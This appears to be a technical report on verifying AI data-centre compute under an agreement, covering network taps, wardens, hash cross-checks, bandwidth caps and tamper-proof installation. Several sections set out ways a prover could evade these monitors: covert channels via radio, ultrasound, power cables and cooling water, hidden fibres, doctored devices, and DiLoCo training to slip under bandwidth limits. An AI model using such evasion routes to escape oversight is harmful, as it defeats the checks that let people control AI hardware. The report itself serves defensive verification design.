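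Signatures could do part of this checking. In the overview, the tap signs its hashes with a key that the prover doesn't have, so the verifier would notice if the re-timer changed one. To expose missing hashes, Cankaya suggests that the tap could also sign a running summary of every hash so far. A processor that detects tampering can also alert the verifier by stopping signing, since the prover can't forge the missing signatures. The verifier would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was tampering or a breakdown.

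But signing creates another problem, which Simmons described in the 1980s. The prover can recompute a hash but not a signature, because it lacks the key. Many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature for the same data, so the tap could choose one that encodes a secret. The prover would find the signature valid and let it through. To prevent this, the parties would need a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. Such schemes exist, but neither the gateway design nor the system overview specifies one.

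### What the parties still have to trust

Cankaya and colleagues say their design needs no processor that both parties trust. This is true in the sense that every processor has at least one independent check on it, but both parties still rely on other parts of the system.

They both have to trust the splitters and isolators. These are easier to inspect than chips, but a thorough inspection may destroy them, so Cankaya wants technicians to be able to replace a part at any moment and send the original to a laboratory. For links that must carry data in one direction only, he also proposes a sending device with a laser but no receiver, a receiving device with no laser, and splitters on both sides of the isolator to reveal any light travelling the wrong way.

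They also have to trust the wiring, which the splitters complicate. To check the warden fully, the prover's checking device needs a copy of the traffic before the warden cleans it. If the fibre with that copy led out of the building, the prover would have an untapped cable carrying the hidden messages the warden is meant to remove. The device must therefore stay inside the guarded area, and anything it sends out must also pass through a warden.

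Each party also relies on its own chips, including the receivers that turn light into bits. The coin-flip devices may be the easiest to supply. Cankaya suggests that ordinary processors might be enough for them, since each device has to satisfy only its owner.

Finally, both parties rely on the specification. Their devices can detect when the warden breaks the rules, but if the rules fail to restrict a header field that can carry hidden data, both devices will approve packets that use it. The TCP receive window could be such a field. Chips from a different supplier would not help, because they would apply the same rules.

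Even perfect observation can only detect an edited message, not stop it. If the warden changes the file name in a deletion command, the prover's device may notice within milliseconds, but the server may already have deleted the wrong file. A second device could hold every packet until both parties approved it, but that device would also sit in the live link and could alter the traffic.

Encrypting traffic between the internet gateway and the servers would prevent such edits, because a server would reject a message altered on the way. But it again raises the question of who chooses the keys.

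Detection after the fact suits the verifier better than the prover. The verifier mainly wants to deter cheating, but the prover has secrets and files to protect, and proving who caused a leak doesn't undo it.

### Several hash processors instead of one

In the gateway design, the verifier relies on a single hash processor. If the prover subverted it, for example by tampering with a chip before installation, the verifier could receive a false record with valid signatures. Cankaya's system overview describes several processors with separate supply chains, which would make this harder. It also includes a gateway on the tap's output, which does the same job as the re-timer on the hash link.

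The benefit depends on how independent the processors are. Suppose the prover has a 10% chance of subverting any one of them. If the chances are independent, it would subvert all three only 0.1% of the time. But if all three use the same model of signal processor to read the light, one attack on that model's manufacturer could defeat them all, and the chance of subverting all three would be close to 10%.

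The parties also need a rule for disagreements. If all three processors must agree, a single faulty one can stop the evidence. If two out of three are enough, the tap can tolerate one fault, but an attacker needs to subvert only two processors. For the closed facility that checks the prover's records, Cankaya recommends at least three computers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and requires agreement before any result leaves. The same rule would be more demanding for a tap, because a tap has to deliver hashes continuously.

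Extra processors make little difference to the prover's own check, because every correct processor produces the same hash. But each one is another device that reads the prover's traffic, so the output gateway has to cover them all.

Redundant processors also need more light. Dividing a signal equally among three receivers reduces the light reaching each one by 4.8 decibels. On a standard 400-gigabit link with a 90/10 splitter, this would leave too little light even for a sensitive avalanche photodiode. The Secure Gateway Device avoids most of this problem because it retransmits the traffic, so its designers can choose lasers strong enough to supply several observers. Redundant processors are therefore easier to use with an active tap than with a purely passive one.

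Earlier research gives some support for checking outputs by comparison. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, in which a small circuit repeats a larger processor's arithmetic before letting the results out. The circuit's FPGA prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that mathematically proving it correct is realistic. But TrustGuard relies on one trusted checker. SAFER PATH, another project he cites, was meant to spread work across different kinds of processor, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it didn't test whether separate supply chains make an attack harder.

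Frequent false alarms would weaken any of these checks. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of the working paper on the forum LessWrong, doubts that defending against a cheater who wants to stay hidden takes few resources. The commenter expects AI agents that look for forbidden uses to raise many false alarms, which a cheating prover could use to persuade the verifier to ignore real ones.

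The objection applies less to hashes, because comparing them involves no judgement about what a message means. But it would apply if clock differences, misread bits and lost packets caused mismatches every day. The parties would then get used to blaming mismatches on faults, and could mistake a real attack for another fault.

### From simulation to hardware

Cankaya and his co-authors first developed the design as a "border patrol device" at a research competition run by Apart Research. In the basic version, the verifier's hash processor sent its hashes straight to the verifier. The re-timer on the hash link appeared only in an appendix, as an enhancement. In the April 2026 version of their paper, the re-timer is part of the main design.

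The team tested the design in a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, more than 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. A simulation can show that the components' rules work together, for instance that a connection still works after the warden changes its numbers. It gives little evidence on whether two observers with separate clocks would agree on the contents of a window, or whether a receiver would misread enough bits to cause false mismatches. It also can't show whether someone with access to the building could reroute a fibre unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues report no hardware tests in the June 2026 paper and say that empirical validation "is still required".

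They argue that the individual parts already exist. The warden is the least mature. Cankaya considers the programmable switch that Xing and colleagues used for NetWarden the most advanced warden so far, and says nobody has yet built one directly into the circuits of an FPGA. He lists building one among the engineering tasks that are ready to start.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small first demonstration with one server running a model, one FPGA-based gateway device and one server for verification. They expect it to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. *If you can't trust then verify*, which proposes a related system called the Glass Perimeter, also describes the remaining work as mostly engineering and says its system is at an early stage.

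Showing that the device withstands an attack is harder than making it work. Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to try to break it, and Cankaya's system overview still lists such attacks on the cross-checking design as future work. In a realistic trial, one team would control the warden and all the prover's devices, and try to get a short message out without the verifier noticing. A second team would control the warden and the verifier's devices, and try to steal an encryption key.

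## Choosing a tap for each link in a data centre

Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Other links in the building carry far more data and can't tolerate a 10-millisecond delay from a warden, so they need a different kind of tap or may have to be left untapped.

Cankaya's research note uses xAI's Colossus 1, a site with 200,000 chips, as its worked example. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the site cost about $9.3 billion. It has roughly 780 units, each with 256 Nvidia chips in 32 servers, so a unit costs about $12 million, including its share of the building.

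Taps at the edge of the building capture all traffic leaving it but miss traffic between machines inside. Similarly, taps on the links between units miss traffic that stays within a unit, and taps between racks miss traffic that stays within a rack.

Some operators run storage traffic and outside traffic through the same switches, while others keep them apart. Separate cables make the verifier's job easier, because an inspector can trace a cable but has to trust that the addresses in a packet are correct.

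| Link | Traffic | Tolerable delay | Suitable tap | What it records | Estimated hardware cost | What could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connection | 0.77 Gbit/s per 256 chips | About 10 milliseconds | Active | Hashes of everything | 0.01% of the site | Secret work with a tiny or well-hidden result |
| Storage network | 1.5 Tbit/s per 256 chips on average | Little | Passive | Hashes of everything | 0.3 to 0.75% | Undeclared use of a declared model |
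| Compute network between units | Up to 204.8 Tbit/s per 256 chips | Almost none | Passive, with a random selector | About 0.01% of the data | 0.2%, or up to 1.5% at lower levels | Brief jobs and jobs inside one unit |
| Links inside a rack | Up to 1,040 Tbit/s per 72 chips | Almost none | Active, built by the manufacturer | Samples | No estimate | Without a tap, anything that fits in the rack |

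### The outside connection

The traffic estimate starts from figures that DeepSeek published about its own service. One of its servers writes about 14,800 tokens a second, or reads about 73,700 tokens of prompts. If 26 of a unit's servers write and six read, the unit writes about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in its own message of about 250 bytes, so the outgoing traffic is

385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits a second.

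Prompts add only about 2%, because a whole prompt fits in one message. The total for the full site is about 600 gigabits a second. The June 2026 paper by Cankaya and colleagues assumes slightly smaller messages and faster chips, which would give 640 gigabits a second. This agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is right, since both rest on DeepSeek's figures.

Nearly all of this traffic is message overhead. In the research note's example message, the token "Hello" takes up five of the 228 characters. Putting ten tokens in each message would cut the total to about 70 gigabits a second and would also make guessing harder.

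Other traffic could raise the total. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as a language model. If that comparison is with bare text, the images would use about five times as much bandwidth as text with its packaging. Operators also download training data and software, and a company that trained one model across several buildings would send gradients over the same connection.

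To allow for this other traffic, Cankaya multiplies his estimate by 100, to 60 terabits a second. Handling that much would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each:

$750,000 + $135,000 = $885,000, or about 0.01% of $9.3 billion.

At the original 600 gigabits a second, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough, at about $12,000. Both cost estimates cover only parts, and leave out engineering, guards, spares and the devices each party uses to watch the warden. Cankaya also sized the FPGAs for reading and hashing packets, not for the warden's connection tables. But even if the complete system cost ten times as much, it would be less than 0.1% of the site's cost.

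The parties could instead put a small tap on each unit's outside link. With one FPGA and two transceivers per unit, the parts for all 780 units would cost about $4.6 million, or 0.05% of the site's cost. A broken tap would then cut off only 256 chips rather than a large part of the site, and the parties could tell from the records which unit did which work.

Units that train a model together exchange data over the compute network, so a verifier who treats each unit as a separate site has to tap those links too, or have them disconnected. In his system overview, Cankaya leaves the parties to negotiate the size of the monitored unit.

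### A year of records

Cankaya and colleagues reach their pessimistic storage estimates for a site of 100,000 chips by giving each token its own message, and each message its own frame and 32-byte hash. At 200 million tokens a second, a year of about 31.5 million seconds produces

hashes: 2 × 10⁸ × 32 bytes × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 200 petabytes

plaintext: 2 × 10⁸ × 200 bytes × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1,260 petabytes.

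The prover would need 45,000 drives of 28 terabytes each to store the plaintext, and the verifier would need about 7,100 to store the hashes. At about €500 per drive, the verifier's drives would cost €3.6 million.

The table changes one of the assumptions at a time.

| Assumption in the estimate | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hash per frame | One hash per 100 frames | Hashes fall from 200 to 2 petabytes |
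| One token per message | Ten tokens per message | Plaintext falls from 1,260 to about 150 petabytes, hashes to 20 |
| The prover stores complete messages | The prover stores each token as a three-byte number and rebuilds the messages | Plaintext falls to about 19 petabytes, plus timestamps and other details |
| Every chip writes answers at full speed all year | Chips write at half that rate on average | Both totals halve |

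Compression would save more, but including other omitted items would raise the cost. The €22.5 million for the prover's drives doesn't include servers to run them, electricity or backup copies. The calculation also leaves out prompts, images and file transfers. The research note estimates that the verifier's storage would roughly triple if the tap logged packet headers as well as hashes. If an agreement required the prover to keep records for ten years, the prover would need ten times the space.

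### The storage network

The storage network connects the chips to the drives that hold datasets, model weights and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). A tap there records which data a training run read and which models the chips loaded.

Each unit in Cankaya's example has 128 storage ports of 200 gigabits a second, or 25.6 terabits a second in total. These ports are mostly idle. DeepSeek's file system moves about 40 gigabytes a second at its peak but about 3 on average. Cankaya assumes 6% average use, or 1.5 terabits a second per unit, which is still about 2,000 times the outside traffic.

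He gives no figure for how much delay the storage network can tolerate. But chips may have to wait when data arrives late, and he warns in his system overview that active wardens on internal links would hurt performance. A passive tap avoids the problem if the link has enough spare optical power.

The tap can still hash everything. Storage traffic comes in bursts, so several units could share a set of processors that handles twice the average, about 3 terabits a second per unit. The prover would have to avoid using all its storage links at full speed at once. Cankaya considers this a minor restriction, because a checkpoint can wait in the servers' memory and move to storage over the next hundred training steps. The taps would show whether the prover complied.

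The research note puts these taps at 0.3 to 0.5% of the site's cost in the main text and 0.6 to 0.75% in an appendix. Adding up the cost of the parts for one unit explains most of the difference.

| Parts for one unit | Cost | Share of $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six FPGAs | $15,000 to $30,000 | 0.13 to 0.25% |
| Receivers for 64 links | $20,000 to $30,000 | 0.17 to 0.25% |
| Total if the network already has single-mode links | $35,000 to $60,000 | 0.3 to 0.5% |
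| New single-mode transceivers at one level | About $40,000 | 0.3% |
| Total with new transceivers | $75,000 to $100,000 | 0.6 to 0.8% |

The lower range therefore fits a network that already has suitable links, and the higher range fits one that needs new transceivers and uses the cheaper receivers. The appendix describes the higher range as the cost without new transceivers, but this doesn't match the prices it lists. For the whole site, the lower range comes to roughly $27 million to $47 million, and the higher range to roughly $59 million to $70 million.

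Even the lower range may assume too few FPGAs. With three to six per unit, each would have to handle 500 gigabits to 1 terabit a second, while the estimate for the outside connection assumes 400 gigabits a second each. At that rate, a unit would need eight FPGAs, which would raise the top of the lower range to about 0.6%.

The prover also has to keep the data behind the hashes. Saving everything that crossed one unit's storage links in a year would take about 6,000 petabytes. But chips read the same datasets and weights repeatedly, so the prover could keep one copy of each file and a log of when the chips read it. If keeping the data is impractical, Cankaya would also let the prover delete it once the closed facility has screened it.

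A storage tap can help catch a prover that loads an undeclared model, but not one that loads a declared model and uses it for something forbidden, because the same weights cross the link either way. A prover might also bring a model in through the outside connection, disguised as an ordinary upload, and keep it in the chips' memory so that it never crosses the storage network.

### The compute network between units

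When many units train one model, each works on different data and they combine their gradients after every step. In Cankaya's example, each unit has 256 links for this, and each link carries 400 gigabits a second in both directions:

256 × 400 gigabits × 2 = 204.8 terabits a second.

This is the links' full capacity, about 270,000 times the unit's outside traffic. Recording all of it would fill a 28-terabyte drive about once a second.

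Delay matters even more here than on the storage network. Suppose a model has 60 layers spread over several servers, and the servers exchange data once per layer. A warden that held each exchange for 10 milliseconds would add 600 milliseconds to the time needed to generate each token, which is normally about 30 milliseconds.

Cankaya proposes a passive splitter on every link, so the prover has no untapped route. The splitters' monitoring outputs all lead to an optical selector, a switch that passes light from one link at a time to a single processor. If the processor records 20 gigabits a second on average, it captures about 0.01% of the unit's capacity.

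He estimates that the selector costs $10,000 to $15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. With splitters, a receiver and other parts, the total is about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. For the whole site, the cost is about $20 million.

Cankaya's estimate probably understates the cost for 400GBASE-DR4 links, because it does not allow for links that spread their data over four fibres each way. With 256 links, a complete tap would need 2,048 splitters, and a selector with 256 inputs could cover only one fibre of each link. Eight such selectors working together would cost $80,000 to $120,000, or 0.7 to 1% of the unit. Links with one fibre per direction would need only two selectors.

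Taps could also go on the links between switches inside a unit, or between switches and servers. They would catch jobs that never leave the unit, but many of those links use multimode fibre, which leaves little light for a splitter. Cankaya estimates that using single-mode equipment at one level would add about 0.1% to the site's cost if ordered from the start, and about 1% if it replaced existing equipment. This is the main reason his estimate for compute taps goes up to 1.5%.

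### Why a small sample can be enough

At the outside connection, one message could carry the whole result of a secret job, so the tap has to hash everything. Large-scale training, by contrast, requires the units to exchange gradients repeatedly, often for weeks, so the verifier needs to catch and recognise only one of those exchanges.

Suppose the tap records one direction of one link for a millisecond, 50 times a second, and picks at random each time. There are 512 possibilities, two for each link. If a secret training run kept just one of them busy all day, the tap would record it about

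50 × 86,400 / 512 ≈ 8,400 times.

If the run used that link only 1% of the time, the tap would still record it about 84 times a day. But a short job that used a single link for ten seconds would escape the tap about 38% of the time. These figures assume that the selector can switch links 50 times a second and that the prover can't tell which link the tap is recording.

The verifier also has to recognise what the tap recorded. Chips exchange tensors, which are large arrays of numbers, and two different computations are very unlikely to produce the same tensor. According to the research note, one gradient tensor reflects at least one whole batch of training examples. A slice of the working data that a model stores for a conversation can identify tens of thousands of tokens.

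It is hard to tell from a tensor alone which part of the computation it comes from. Cankaya would have the prover label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that the closed facility can rerun the right part. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the labels, because a rerun based on a false label would produce numbers that don't match the transfer.

Replay is likely to be the bottleneck. The tap in this example makes about 4.3 million recordings per unit each day. If one in 512 came from a secret run, the verifier would need to replay about 1,500 random recordings for a 95% chance of finding at least one from that run. If the secret run used its link only 1% of the time, the verifier would need to replay about 150,000.

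Storage is another limit. Small rounding differences would change a hash, so Cankaya suggests that the tap could keep the sampled tensors instead, and the facility could check whether the replay comes close enough. At 20 gigabits a second, one unit would produce about 80 petabytes of samples a year. At €500 per 28-terabyte drive, storing them would cost about €1.4 million, more than a tenth of the price of the unit. Storing a week's samples would cost about €27,000, roughly the price of the tap. The verifier would therefore need to check samples quickly and delete them, or take far fewer samples. The drives would also contain the prover's gradients in readable form, so they would have to stay inside the guarded area.

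### Links inside a rack

The fastest links connect chips within a rack. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, 72 chips share copper links with a total capacity of 130 terabytes a second. That is about 14 terabits a second per chip, compared with 0.8 on the compute network between units.

Baker and colleagues also consider tapping individual chips, on their links either to one another or to memory. They expect this to be very difficult because the links are proprietary and manufacturers put the memory in the same package as the chip. They see taps on the links between servers as more practical, but warn that taps further from the chips may reveal less.

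A tap on these copper links would have to be active and built in by the manufacturer. Cankaya gives no price but expects the work to be costly and complex. Even a retimer's 60-nanosecond delay is considered significant on these links.

Without such taps, any job that fits in a rack is invisible while it runs. The 72 chips share 13.5 terabytes of memory, enough for several copies of a one-terabyte model. Cankaya says that a single rack of Nvidia's planned NVL576, with about 150 terabytes, could train a model comparable to the leading ones of early 2026. He does not say how long that would take, which matters because a job that took years would worry a verifier less. The taps on the storage network and the outside connection could still record the data going into the rack and the results coming out.

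The estimates for the other three kinds of link add up to about 0.5% to 2.3% of the site's cost, or roughly $47 million to $210 million. Cankaya's system overview says the whole verification system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The taps alone could use up that 1%, which would also have to cover guards and chips to replay the work.

### Encrypted links

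A tap on an encrypted link records ciphertext, which nobody can check without the key. The two main sources disagree about how often traffic is encrypted at the edge of the building. Cankaya's April 2026 note says it is often already readable there, because operators decrypt it closer to their users. The June paper by Cankaya and colleagues says it normally arrives encrypted and a gateway inside decrypts it. The parties would have to find out which is true of each site and put the tap where the traffic is readable.

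If the traffic stays encrypted beyond that point, a tap can still work as long as the operator holds the keys. The tap hashes the ciphertext, and the prover gives the closed facility the key for any session (one encrypted conversation between two machines) that the verifier challenges. The session is over by then, so the key no longer protects live traffic. Neither the passive tap nor the verifier needs the key.

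This doesn't work if the hardware hides the keys from the operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the people who run the machine. Cloud customers use these environments so they don't have to trust the cloud company. If the keys exist only inside the environment and it deletes them after each session, the prover can't hand them over. The record would then show how much data crossed the link, but not what the data was.

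The parties would have a few options, all with drawbacks:

- **Leave the tapped links unencrypted.** Baker and colleagues suggest not using protected environments in normal operation, except for occasional tests on a small share of the hardware. Customers would lose their protection against the operator. Cankaya argues that taps partly replace it, because they record any customer data that leaves the building. But they would expose a theft only afterwards, and only if somebody checked the right record.
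- **Release the keys under control.** Baker and colleagues also suggest disclosing them only to chips that the prover oversees. This depends on whether the hardware allows it.
- **Decrypt in transit.** An active tap could sit between the two machines, decrypt the traffic, record it and encrypt it again. Each machine would have to accept the tap as its partner, which is exactly what the protection exists to prevent. The tap would also hold live keys and readable data and could change what it forwards, so both parties would have to trust it more than a warden that sees only ciphertext.
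- **Let the protected hardware do the checking.** Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending a feature with which chips already prove what code they are running. Combined with tamper-evident cameras, it could cover a whole data centre and show, for example, that a certain model was running with its safeguards on.

Aarne's approach could reveal more than a tap on an encrypted link would, and operators have commercial reasons to want it. But a rival state would have to trust the manufacturer of the chip that issues the proof.

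For now, most internal links don't pose this problem. Cankaya reported that, as of April 2026, Nvidia was adding encryption to its chip-to-chip and storage links, while Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq did not encrypt the links between their AI chips. He expected fast encrypted transfers between Nvidia servers to need at least the Rubin generation, which was still to come when he wrote.

### Limiting bandwidth instead

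The bandwidth cap that Scher and Thiergart discuss depends only on how much data crosses a link and how fast, so it works on encrypted links even if nobody can recover the keys. The cap has to be high enough for a model to answer users but too low for large-scale training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much the two kinds of traffic differ. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so a full set of gradients at two bytes each is about 1.34 terabytes. Every copy of the model has to send and receive that much at each training step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a step takes about ten seconds, which gives an average of about 134 gigabytes a second in each direction. A 72-chip rack that answers users with 10,000 tokens a second per chip produces only about 1.4 megabytes a second at two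 bytes per token, which is about a hundred thousand times less.

They also ran a small test with two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Answering text prompts used about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would therefore allow both of these uses and prevent training, but loading a model onto the chips also exceeded that limit. The parties would need an exception for loading, such as having a server check the model before passing it on.

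The researchers then tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone and shares its results only occasionally. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

But a limit of 1 megabyte a second may be too strict for a real service, because the estimate of two bytes per token leaves out the packaging. With 250-byte messages, the same 72-chip rack would send 180 megabytes a second. If the parties raised the limit to 200 megabytes a second to allow this, one DiLoCo exchange of 1.34 terabytes would take about 6,700 seconds. The 500 training steps before it take 5,000 seconds, so the run would take only about 2.3 times as long as it would without a limit. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take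 about 270 times as long. To keep the limit strict, the operator could have the chips send bare tokens and have a server outside the limited group add the packaging.

In the test, the monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. It also took readings only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could go undetected until they triggered a separate alarm for hourly volume. A more trustworthy version would need separate hardware. A passive tap that reported only byte counts could detect a violation, but enforcing the cap requires a device in the link that can hold back traffic, which could also interrupt the prover's service.

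The prover reveals much less than with a full tap. Byte counts show how busy a service is and perhaps something about the size of its models, but nobody has to store or replay users' messages. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that a company could install the software version with a few person-weeks of work and no new equipment.

But the limit can't show which model is running or what people use it for. It may also miss some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, which consists largely of a model producing answers, and methods that update only a small share of the weights. Small training runs can stay within one group of chips, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that bandwidth inside a server would help identify them, since training and answering users both involve heavy traffic there.

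How much this matters depends on the agreement. If it only bans large new training runs, a strict limit could provide much of the evidence at little cost. If it allows only approved models, or forbids certain uses of them, the verifier needs to know what the chips computed. For rules like these, Cankaya's system overview rejects broad measures, such as the share of computing used for training, as too weak to stop secret development or use.

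## Installing the taps, running them and judging a mismatch

A tap records only the link it sits on, so the parties first have to find every other way in or out of the monitored hardware. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and inspections already prevent other connections. Cankaya leaves secure setup out of his system overview and lists how to install and power the taps as open questions.

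He says guards, cameras and sensors should continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, the taps' cabling and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check a random sample of the optical parts, sensors and seals, and confirm who made each device. The table lists these checks in order, along with others that the designs seem to need.

| Step | Both kinds of tap | Active taps only |
|---|---|---|
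| Map the paths | Trace every cable, pipe and possible radio path to the chips | List every header field the warden must control |
| Select devices | Take a random share apart | Include the warden and the coin-flip devices |
| Guard them in transit | Seal the crates and send people from both sides with them | No extra check |
| Install them | Watch each splice together and measure the light before and after | Seal the bypass switch and monitor its position |
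| Test them | Send known data and compare the hashes | Check that connections survive, planted hidden messages fail and a spare takes over |
| Repeat the checks | Swap out random parts without notice and trace the cables again | Repeat the hidden-message and takeover tests |

### Paths around the tap

If one path has no tap, a prover can send undeclared traffic along it and only declared work through the tap, and every hash will match. A hidden 400-gigabit fibre could carry a terabyte of model weights in 20 seconds, and fibre is thin enough to hide inside almost any solid object.

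MIRI's May 2026 study covers less obvious paths and ways to block them. The table adds how long each path would take to carry a terabyte.

| Path | Speed (bits per second) | Time for a terabyte | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips | 300,000 at close range | 10 months | Metal enclosure, jammer and antenna |
| Ultrasound through air | 800,000 over 0.7 metres | 4 months | The same enclosure, with sound sensors |
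| Ultrasound through steel | 17 million through 6 centimetres | 5 days | Air gaps between racks and vibration-damping supports |
| Electrical signals in power cables | Several million | Weeks | Filters and added noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Months to years | Electrical grounding of the water and pipes |

Most of these speeds require purpose-built transmitters, which inspectors could look for. The exception is the radio signal, which needs only ordinary memory chips and still carried 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete. The ranges are short, so the prover would also need a receiver nearby.

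MIRI aims to limit leakage from each rack or group of racks to a few kilobits a second, not to stop it entirely. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than three years.

The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information a noisy channel can carry:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal's power divided by the noise's. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the hidden signal. A metal enclosure weakens the signal, and a jammer strengthens the noise.

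A jammer would normally drown out the verifier's own sensors too. MIRI suggests switching the jammer off for brief, unpredictable moments so the sensors can take readings. Alternatively, the sensors could receive a copy of the jamming noise and subtract it, as engineers have already done with ordinary radios.

Power cables are harder to protect, because a filter that lets mains electricity through also passes other low frequencies. MIRI calculates that the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit could still carry 640,000 to 4.3 million bits a second through commercial filters. It expects added noise to cut this to tens of bits a second per cable. That would still total roughly 1,000 to 6,000 bits a second, so the power cables alone could use up the unit's allowance.

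The allowances also add up across a site. With 72 chips per rack, a site of 200,000 chips would have about 350 eight-rack units. If each unit leaked 5 kilobits a second, they would send out a terabyte in less than two months. But the prover would have to hide the leak in every unit, which would give inspectors many chances to find it.

MIRI leaves out heat and magnetic signals because they are too slow to carry much data, though even a slow signal could carry a yes-or-no answer.

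The equipment would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. That share is ten to fifty times what Cankaya estimates for taps on the outside connection. The estimate for the equipment doesn't include guards or inspections, and taking ten racks apart could destroy $40 million of hardware.

These figures come from a three-week survey that didn't include building a prototype. The price of power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers mostly build them by hand, to order. MIRI is unsure whether even a destructive inspection would find the best-hidden devices.

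### Choosing devices and guarding them

When one party supplies a device, the other has reason to fear a backdoor. Destroying a small random sample to inspect it would probably miss a single doctored device. The odds of catching one improve if the supplier delivers two devices for every position and the other party picks one to install and one to take apart.

If the supplier doctors one device, it has a 50% chance of ending up in the laboratory. If it doctors one device in each of ten pairs, the chance that all ten escape inspection is

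(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

Doctoring both devices in a pair doesn't help, because one of them is certain to go to the laboratory. This assumes that the laboratory can recognise a doctored chip. For the edge taps of a 200,000-chip site, a second set of 150 FPGAs would cost about $750,000.

The choice of which devices to inspect and which to install has to come after delivery, so that the supplier can't send clean devices to the laboratory and doctored ones to the data centre. Both parties then need to keep the device chosen for installation in view until it is in place. Devices inspected in the laboratory shouldn't return to service, since the inspecting party could have altered them.

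Seals can help reveal tampering during transport. MIRI suggests casting electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles, after which inspectors would record the particles' exact positions. Opening the resin would disturb the pattern, but an intact pattern would not rule out tampering during manufacture. Cankaya would use seals only alongside guards and cameras, because neither party knows everything the other can do.

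### Installing and testing

When technicians splice in a splitter, both parties can measure the light before and after. If more light is lost than the splitter and splices account for, someone may have added another splitter. The tap also needs a power supply that the prover can't secretly switch off, perhaps one with a battery.

The parties can then send known data through the link and compare the tap's hashes with the ones they expect. They should generate the data jointly at random, so that a doctored tap can't recognise it. On a full 100-gigabit link with 250-byte packets and 100 packets per hash, an hour's test would produce 1.8 billion hashes. If no hashes were wrong, the parties could be 95% confident that the error rate under test conditions was below about two in a billion. A tap could still work correctly during the test but not afterwards, which is one reason to repeat inspections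 without notice.

For an active tap, the parties would also try to send hidden messages in port numbers, packet timing and packet order. They would also switch off the warden during live connections to see whether the spare takes over.

Even a perfect tap can't show what entered the building before it started recording. Cankaya describes a way to clear memory in which the verifier fills it with random data, then asks for random pieces back to check that the data is there. He expects this to take tens of minutes for a pod's fast memory and hours for the drives inside its servers. Doing it just before the taps start recording would remove any undeclared model already in that memory.

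### A trial at a nuclear fuel plant

Nuclear inspectors have already tested a way to copy an operator's signals without affecting the operator. The paper *Enhanced Data Authentication System* explains that the inspector needs to know that the copy is true and complete, and the operator needs to know that copying doesn't put the plant at unacceptable risk.

In *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe a small box that fits into the cable between a measuring instrument and the operator's computer. The operator's wire runs straight through the box. A side branch copies the signal across an electrical barrier to a processor, which timestamps, signs and encrypts the copy for the inspector.

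The box is a passive tap on a copper cable because the operator's signal continues even if the box's powered processor fails. The cable carries data far more slowly than the links between AI chips, which makes this kind of copying much easier.

Thomas (2016), in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, lists five kinds of acceptance test:

- **Non-interference:** the box can't corrupt the operator's signal, even when it fails.
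- **Cryptography:** the copied data stays confidential and authentic.
- **Completeness:** the copy matches the original byte for byte.
- **Robustness:** the box works correctly with unusually demanding data.
- **Longevity:** it keeps working over long periods.

The box passed all of them. A network tap would need similar tests, though it would send the verifier hashes instead of readable data.

Sandia National Laboratories then tried two boxes with Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear material in the EU, at the Springfields fuel plant in the United Kingdom. One box copied data from a barcode scanner and the other from a scale, both at the point where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride entered and left. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes copied all 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events correctly over nine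 months. The operator was satisfied that the boxes hadn't interfered with the plant.

The trial is good evidence that an operator can tolerate such a device. It is weaker evidence about accuracy at AI speeds, since 1,361 correct events only establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.2%. The plant's operator also cooperated, so the trial didn't test how well the device resists cheating.

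It also took a long time to arrange. Work on an agreement began in 2006, and the trial ended in November 2015. Cankaya wants AI verification equipment to be ready within weeks or months.

### When a tap fails

The Springfields design prioritizes the operator's service. The operator can even unplug the box and join the two ends of the cable. The early prototype couldn't detect a disconnected cable, but Thomas's 2016 presentation includes a detector that can. The box also sends regular "heartbeat" messages, so the inspector notices when it stops working.

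For AI taps, the parties have to decide in advance who loses out when equipment fails.

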